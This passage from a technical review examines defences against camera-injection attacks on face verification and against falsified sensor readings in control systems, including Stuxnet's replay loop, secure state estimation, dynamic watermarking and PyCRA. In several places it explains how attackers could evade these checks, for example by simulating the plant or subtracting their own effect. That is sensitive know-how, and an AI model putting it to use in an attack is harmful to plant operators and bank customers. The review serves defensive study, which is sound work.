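No single sign works for every browser and device, so the team trained two standard decision-tree models, and a combination of them, on the measurements. They had 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 with virtual cameras, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. They report these error rates at three thresholds:

| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) |
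|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Only the most lenient setting looks usable, and it still turns away one genuine user in seven. If 100 out of 10,000 sessions were attacks, this setting would stop 90 of them and about 1,445 genuine users, so 94% of the people it refused would be genuine. The result for the strictest setting is also very uncertain, because a fifth of the attacks is about 562 sessions, and 0.1% of that is less than one session. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say that training on a larger dataset gave noticeably better results, but they don't give the figures.

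The mix of devices is another reason for caution. Attacks made up 4% of Android sessions, 35% of Windows sessions and 96% of Linux sessions, and only nine Linux sessions were genuine. Response times also depend on the device and browser, so the models may partly have learned to recognise Linux and Windows. Error rates for each platform would show how much this matters.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend the lenient setting as one layer among several, with later layers catching the attacks it misses. This could work for crude face swaps, but it would not help much against a genuine recording of the victim, which contains nothing for an image detector to find.

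The method assumes that the attacker cannot control how the camera responds to requests. The researchers concede that an attacker could falsify the responses, but think the effort would probably exceed the benefit. That may be true of the software in their dataset, which nobody had designed to evade this test. But attackers would have a reason to try if many banks adopted the test, and the study includes no such adaptive attack. The study also leaves out injection methods that don't use a virtual camera.

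### One detector for both kinds of attack

Xu and colleagues report that existing anti-spoofing models perform poorly against injected deepfakes, adversarial noise and recordings. They recommend using single-image models only for low-value transactions on trusted devices.

Researchers have since trained detectors on both physical and digital fakes. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which joint training on appearance and pulse signals improved generalisation on both tasks. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) describes a small network that learns from matched pairs of live and fake images. In a challenge at the ICCV 2025 computer-vision conference, its error was 2.10%, among the best results. That figure averages the rate of fakes accepted as live (APCER)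 and the rate of live faces rejected as fake (BPCER), so it doesn't show whether the network detected prints and deepfakes equally well.

The benchmarks' "digital" category is also narrower than its name suggests. *UniShield* (2026) uses UniAttackData, which it calls the largest public benchmark for the combined task. UniAttackData has 1,800 live videos and 26,906 fake ones, made with two physical and 12 digital kinds of attack. *UniShield* groups them into prints, screen replays, face swaps, edited faces, faces animated from another video and adversarial changes. All of these involve re-filming or altering the face. An untouched recording of the victim, injected behind the camera, would look like one of the live videos. A low error on such a benchmark is good evidence that one network can recognise many kinds of fake face, but not that it can detect an injected recording of a real one.

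If the software receives only images, an injection attacker can do everything a person with a mask can do, and more. This no longer holds once the system can also check the camera, because an injection may disturb the camera's behaviour, while a mask leaves it normal. A defence that checks only the camera can therefore stop an injection attack but miss a mask.

### Signed images

A camera could prove where its images come from by signing them. The server sends a fresh random number n, and the camera returns the video v with a signature

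s = Sign(k, (v, n))

where k is a secret key stored in the camera. The server can check the signature without knowing k. Changing any pixel after the signing makes the signature invalid, and an old signed video fails because it contains the wrong n.

Signing the video works only if the attacker can't extract the key or feed false data into the camera before the signing step. A genuine camera would sign video of whatever is in front of it, including a mask. Signing would therefore force an injection attacker to present something to the camera instead, and the older detectors and their measured error rates apply to that kind of attack.

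A weaker version, device attestation, uses evidence from the phone or computer that its software is unmodified. This works only if the attacker cannot modify that software undetected. On a computer with a plug-in camera, attestation may still provide little evidence about the camera, and Carta lists hardware that imitates a camera among the known injection methods.

NIST recommends authenticating the sensor or using device attestation but doesn't require either. The European specification and the ISO/IEC draft both exclude cryptographic features from their tests. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cited experts who considered firmware-level signing in cameras technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many consumer cameras lack this protection, and a bank that required it would turn away customers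 who own them.

### Live challenges

A challenge asks for something the attacker could not have known in advance. The software may tell the user to turn their head or say certain words. It can also flash random colours on the screen and check that the light reflected from the face changes to match. With eight colours and six flashes, for example, there are 262,144 possible sequences, so an old recording would almost never show the right one. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues list a 2015 detector that used such reflections. Secret test signals in control systems work in a similar way.

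Challenges make up for the main weakness of image detectors because they work even against a perfect recording. They depend on the attacker being unable to produce a convincing response in time. A live face swap makes this less certain, since a real person sits in front of a real camera, turns when asked and has the right colours on their skin. The swap only has to preserve the movement and the lighting.

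Some challenges are meant to make face-swapping software fail visibly. When a human agent conducts the check by video, NIST requires random cues and suggests asking the user to move an object between the camera and their face. Moving the object may expose today's swaps, but only if the software handles a covered face badly, and an attacker can keep practising with better software before the call.

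## Control systems whose sensor readings are replaced

Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, attacked the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out from its code how an early version operated. The malware took over the controllers that read the plant's pressure sensors and moved its valves. When it attacked, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm software. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the false values and its commands no longer reached the valves.

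The later and better-known version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors. Langner says it suspended the control program, so any display would have kept showing the last speed, which looked normal because the speed hardly ever changes. He rejects the common claim that this version, like the earlier one, replayed readings. Staff in the centrifuge hall could still have heard the rotors slow from 63,000 to 120 revolutions per minute if they had taken off their ear protection. It is uncertain how much damage either version did.

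The early version fully controlled the readings it needed to falsify. Many attackers would reach only some of a plant's sensors, and control theorists have worked out exactly how many sensors with false readings a system can tolerate.

### Outvoting a minority of false sensors

The standard model describes a plant by a list of numbers x, its state, which might hold temperatures and pressures. Leaving out noise, it is

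xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + aₜ

where u holds the commands, y the readings of the plant's p sensors, and A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers that the defender knows. The attacker picks s sensors and adds errors a of any size to them. The defender knows s but not which sensors are false.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied when a computer can still work out a plant's true state after an attacker replaces some of its sensor readings. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, stated the condition in terms of observability. A plant is observable if its readings over time determine its state. When the attacker controls at most s sensors, the defender can recover the state if the plant stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

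To recover the state when s sensors are false, the defender must be able to determine it from the sensors left after any 2s are removed. Suppose two states could both account for the readings, each with its own set of s false sensors. The sensors outside both sets are correct under either explanation, so both states must produce the same readings on them. The two sets together contain at most 2s sensors. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they are not enough, the attacker can make one state look exactly like the other, and no program can tell which is real.

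For example, a tank at 80°C might have five thermometers, two of which falsely read 60°C. The defender sees 80, 80, 80, 60 and 60. At least three thermometers agree only on 80, so it must be right if at most two are false. One thermometer is enough to measure the temperature, so any four could be removed.

If three of the five thermometers are false and agree on 60°C instead of the true 80°C, the defender sees 80, 80, 60, 60 and 60. A program that assumes at most two are false reports 60°C as certain. A program that allows for three cannot rule out either temperature, because a tank at 60°C with two false thermometers could give the same readings. In general, recovery is impossible once at least half the sensors are false, because it depends on the sensors that remain after removing twice the number of false ones, and none remain.

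A defender needs fewer intact sensors to detect an attack than to correct it. If an attacker falsifies four of five thermometers, the fifth still disagrees with them, so the defender knows that something is wrong. The disagreement disappears only when all five report the same false temperature.

A majority of honest sensors is necessary but may not be sufficient. For example, a cart on a track might have one position sensor and four speedometers. If an attacker shifts the position reading by ten centimetres from the start, the speedometer readings remain consistent with it, because speed shows how far the cart has moved but not where it began. To tolerate one false sensor of any kind, the cart needs three position sensors. Checking a large plant for such gaps takes a lot of work. With 20 sensors, of which five may be false, the check has to consider removing each possible set of ten sensors,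 and there are 184,756 such sets.

Real readings are also noisy. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) confirms that the condition is necessary and sufficient without noise, and extends the analysis to noisy plants, where the defender can only estimate the state. Noise does little harm in the thermometer example. If the three honest thermometers read 79.8, 80.1 and 80.3, the median of all five readings stays between 79.8 and 80.3, whatever the two false readings are.

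### How far the likeness to a patch goes

An attacker who controls s sensors is much like a patch-limited attacker. Both can make errors of any size in a few places, and the defender doesn't know where. The defenses also share a doubling, since PatchCleanser's certificate requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks, and recovering the plant's state requires the plant to stay observable after any two sets of s sensors are removed.

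The attacker can replace readings from sensors that aren't next to each other, which allows more freedom than a sticker does. The larger difference is that thermometers in the same tank give redundant readings, while the pixels of a photograph are mostly not redundant. If a patch hides a pedestrian, the unaltered pixels around it can't be used to correct the error because they don't show the pedestrian.

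The plant's equations also allow a stronger guarantee. Whether the plant stays observable depends on A and C, not on the current state, so one check covers every temperature the tank could have. Nobody has comparable equations for photographs, and a masking defence has to be checked again for each picture.

### A secret signal in the commands

When an attacker replaces every sensor reading, the control system has no genuine reading to compare the false ones with. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed testing whether the readings respond to something the attacker doesn't know. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, describes the method and its drawback.

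They start from a common alarm. A program called a Kalman filter predicts the next readings from the earlier ones and the commands, and the χ² (chi-squared) detector adds up the squared errors of the last T predictions:

gₖ = Σ zᵢᵀ P⁻¹ zᵢ, with an alarm if gₖ > η

Here zᵢ is the difference between the readings and the prediction at step i, P is the usual spread of those differences, and η is the threshold. With m sensors and no attack, g averages mT.

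A replayed recording often passes this test because it came from the real plant and obeys the plant's equations. The filter at first expects something else, but it corrects its estimate with every reading it receives. How fast the mismatch fades depends on the matrix

M = (A + BL)(I − KC)

where L sets how strongly the controller reacts to the estimated state and K how strongly the filter reacts to new readings. If M is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any error, the detector soon raises alarms no more often than it does without an attack. If M is unstable, the mismatch grows and the replay gives itself away.

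Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is a physical watermark, a small random signal added to every command:

uₖ = u\*ₖ + Δuₖ, with Δuₖ ~ N(0, Q)

where u\* is the best command for controlling the plant and Q sets the strength of the signal. The real plant responds to the signal, and the filter, which knows it, predicts the response. A recording contains the response to an old signal and lacks the response to the new one. Under replay, the detector's average score therefore rises from mT to

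mT + 2T · tr(Cᵀ P⁻¹ C U), where U = BQBᵀ + MUMᵀ

The matrix U describes how far the signal's effects spread through the filter's estimates, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor of 2 accounts for both the old response and the missing new one.

The signal also disturbs the plant. Engineers often measure control performance by a cost J, an average penalty for being off target and for using large commands. The watermark raises it by

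ΔJ = tr[ (V + BᵀSB) Q ]

where V is the penalty on commands and S reflects the later cost of a disturbance. Both the gain in detection and the loss in performance are proportional to Q, so a signal with twice the variance doubles both.

For a sense of scale, take the simplest plant, with one state, one sensor and one command:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + noise

yₜ = xₜ + noise

If both noises have a variance of 1 and errors and commands are penalised equally, J is 2.24 without a watermark. A watermark with a variance of 0.1 raises J by 0.26, or 12%, but raises the detector's average score under replay by only 8%. The score fluctuates so much that the detector would need to average it over about 3,000 readings before that 8% rise equalled three standard deviations of the average in normal operation.

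A better detector uses the random numbers that went into the commands, which the defender knows. It calculates what the errors should look like if the readings don't depend on those numbers, then checks for that pattern. In the same example, this detector needs only about 230 readings to achieve the same separation. Liu and colleagues describe the optimal detector of this kind.

The false-alarm rate may be harder to predict in practice than the formulas suggest. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, a 2018 comparison, notes that engineers usually calculate this rate by assuming that successive errors are independent, and that simulations had shown that this assumption causes a consistent error.

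### When the watermark fails

A watermark exposes replayed sensor readings because they don't respond to it. An attacker who understands the plant has at least two better options than replay.

One attack on a watermarked control system is to read the commands after the controller has added the watermark, feed them into a simulation of the plant and report the simulated readings. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* considers an attacker who knows the system and can read some of the commands and sensor readings in real time. The paper proposes a more robust watermark and detector for this case.

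The other way works without seeing the watermark. Suppose the attacker can read the true sensors and sends the plant a harmful command of their own. In a linear plant, the effects of different commands add up, so the attacker can subtract the effect of their command from the true reading. If it has warmed the tank by five degrees, they subtract five and pass on the rest, which still contains the response to the watermark. The attacker needs an accurate model of the plant to calculate this effect, and errors in the model may show up in the readings they pass on.

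An attacker can infer a model of the plant by eavesdropping, without needing a leaked one. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues distinguish attackers who only eavesdrop from those who also infer such a model. They show that the original watermark detects only the first kind.

A watermark would probably have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop, unless the malware also controlled the program that checked the watermark. But the attackers knew the plant in great detail, and their code sat between the controller and the valves, where it could have read every watermarked command. So they could have replaced the loop with a simulation of the plant.

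Defenders have looked for secrets that are harder to learn. Some add several watermarks. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe a "moving target" defence, which changes the system's dynamics so that the attacker's model goes out of date. Another method, in Liu and colleagues' survey, transforms each sensor's output before it is sent and reverses the transformation at the other end. This doesn't reduce control performance because it leaves the commands unchanged. It can't help if the attacker falsifies the physical signal before the sensor measures it, since the sensor would transform the false reading too.

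No defence that relies on sensor readings works against an attacker who controls all of them and can calculate exactly how a healthy plant would respond to each command.

### Turning the sensor's own signal off

Some sensors can be tested without disturbing the plant. Active sensors, such as lidar, radar and the magnetic sensors that count a car's wheel turns, send out energy and measure what comes back. If one stops sending, the returning signal should stop too.

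PyCRA uses this fact to catch attackers who send false signals from outside. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, extended the method from a 2015 version. The sensor multiplies its usual signal A(t) by a random switch:

B(t) = u(t) · A(t), where u(t) is 0 or 1

When u is 0, the sensor sends no signal, so any signal it receives comes from someone else. The attacker doesn't know when the sensor will next go silent, just as someone taking a face check doesn't know which colour the screen will flash next.

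An attacker who listens to the sensor can stop as soon as it does, but no transmitter can stop instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal took 35, so the attack was gone long before the sensor fell silent. Shoukry and colleagues got round this with a model of how the sensor's signal fades. They subtract the predicted signal from the measured one and raise an alarm if the average squared difference is too large:

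g = (1/T) Σ ( y − ŷ )²

The difference exceeded the threshold right after the switch, while the attacker's signal was still fading.

The same difference can help recover the true reading. In another example, the sensor picked up signals at 50 and 120 cycles per second, and it was unclear at first which came from the wheel. During a silence, the 50-cycle signal faded as the model predicted. The 120-cycle signal did not, so the sensor could reject it.

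A sufficiently fast attacker could still escape detection, because the sensor takes measurements at intervals. If the false signal stops between two measurements, the second shows no trace of it. Shoukry and colleagues therefore added a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is weak compared with the noise, so that the attacker needs longer to notice that it has stopped. This allows more time to detect the attack but makes the sensor's signal poorer. The guarantee depends on how quickly anyone can detect a change in noise, not on how fast the attacker's equipment is.

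PyCRA also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the sensor, its software or the object it measures. Stuxnet altered readings after the sensors had taken them, so switching off a sensor's signal would have exposed the attack only if the attack code failed to imitate the effect on the readings. Passive sensors, such as thermometers and ordinary cameras, emit no signal to switch off. For a camera on a robot, the defender can use the robot's movements as the challenge instead.

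### Machine tools, cars and a robot arm

Researchers have recently tried to make watermarks less disruptive by changing their strength as needed. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthens it when the readings look suspicious. It was tested on a digital copy of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical stepper motor. It detected replays faster than fixed watermarks did and disturbed the machines less. The attacker in these tests replayed recordings and didn't know the watermark, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker with a good model of the machine.

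A field test with two cars shows that a watermark can still be detected despite the effects of tyres, road and weather. In *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025), a self-driving car added a watermark of random changes to its brake commands while a roadside radar measured the speed of both cars. The researchers correctly matched the self-driving car to its network address by checking which car's speed responded to the changes. The test did not include an attack, but this kind of check would be hard to fool from inside the car's network because the radar is outside the car.

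*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a camera. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker has complete control of the camera and replaces the whole video stream with an earlier recording.

Camera images can't be modelled with a simple equation, as a tank can, so the team trained a network instead. An encoder reduces each image from 76,800 colour and depth values to 64 numbers. A second network predicts how those 64 numbers will change over the next four frames, given the commands, including the watermark. The detector compares the prediction with the camera's images and accumulates the differences over time.

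| Runs out of 30 | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected | 0 | 29 |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged | 0 | 6 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds, or about 37 frames. A false alarm in one normal run out of five is too many for a factory, and with only 30 runs the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%. The watermark made the detector more sensitive in both conditions, but the gap between 29 and 6 alarms is far too large for that alone to explain.

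In a separate test, the arm was set to stop when the detector reported an attack with high confidence. Without this stop, the arm came within 3 centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 replayed runs, while the recording showed it moving safely away. With the stop, it never came that close, though in two runs it stopped before the attack had begun.

The stop worked because the attacker controlled only the camera. The robot still had untampered readings of its arm's position and speed, and used them to brake. Those readings might also expose some replays without a watermark, because after a while the arm in the recording would no longer match its measured position. Parameshwaran and colleagues do not test this simpler check. They also assume that the attacker can't observe the watermark. A generated video that responded to the robot's real movements would be a much harder test than a recording.
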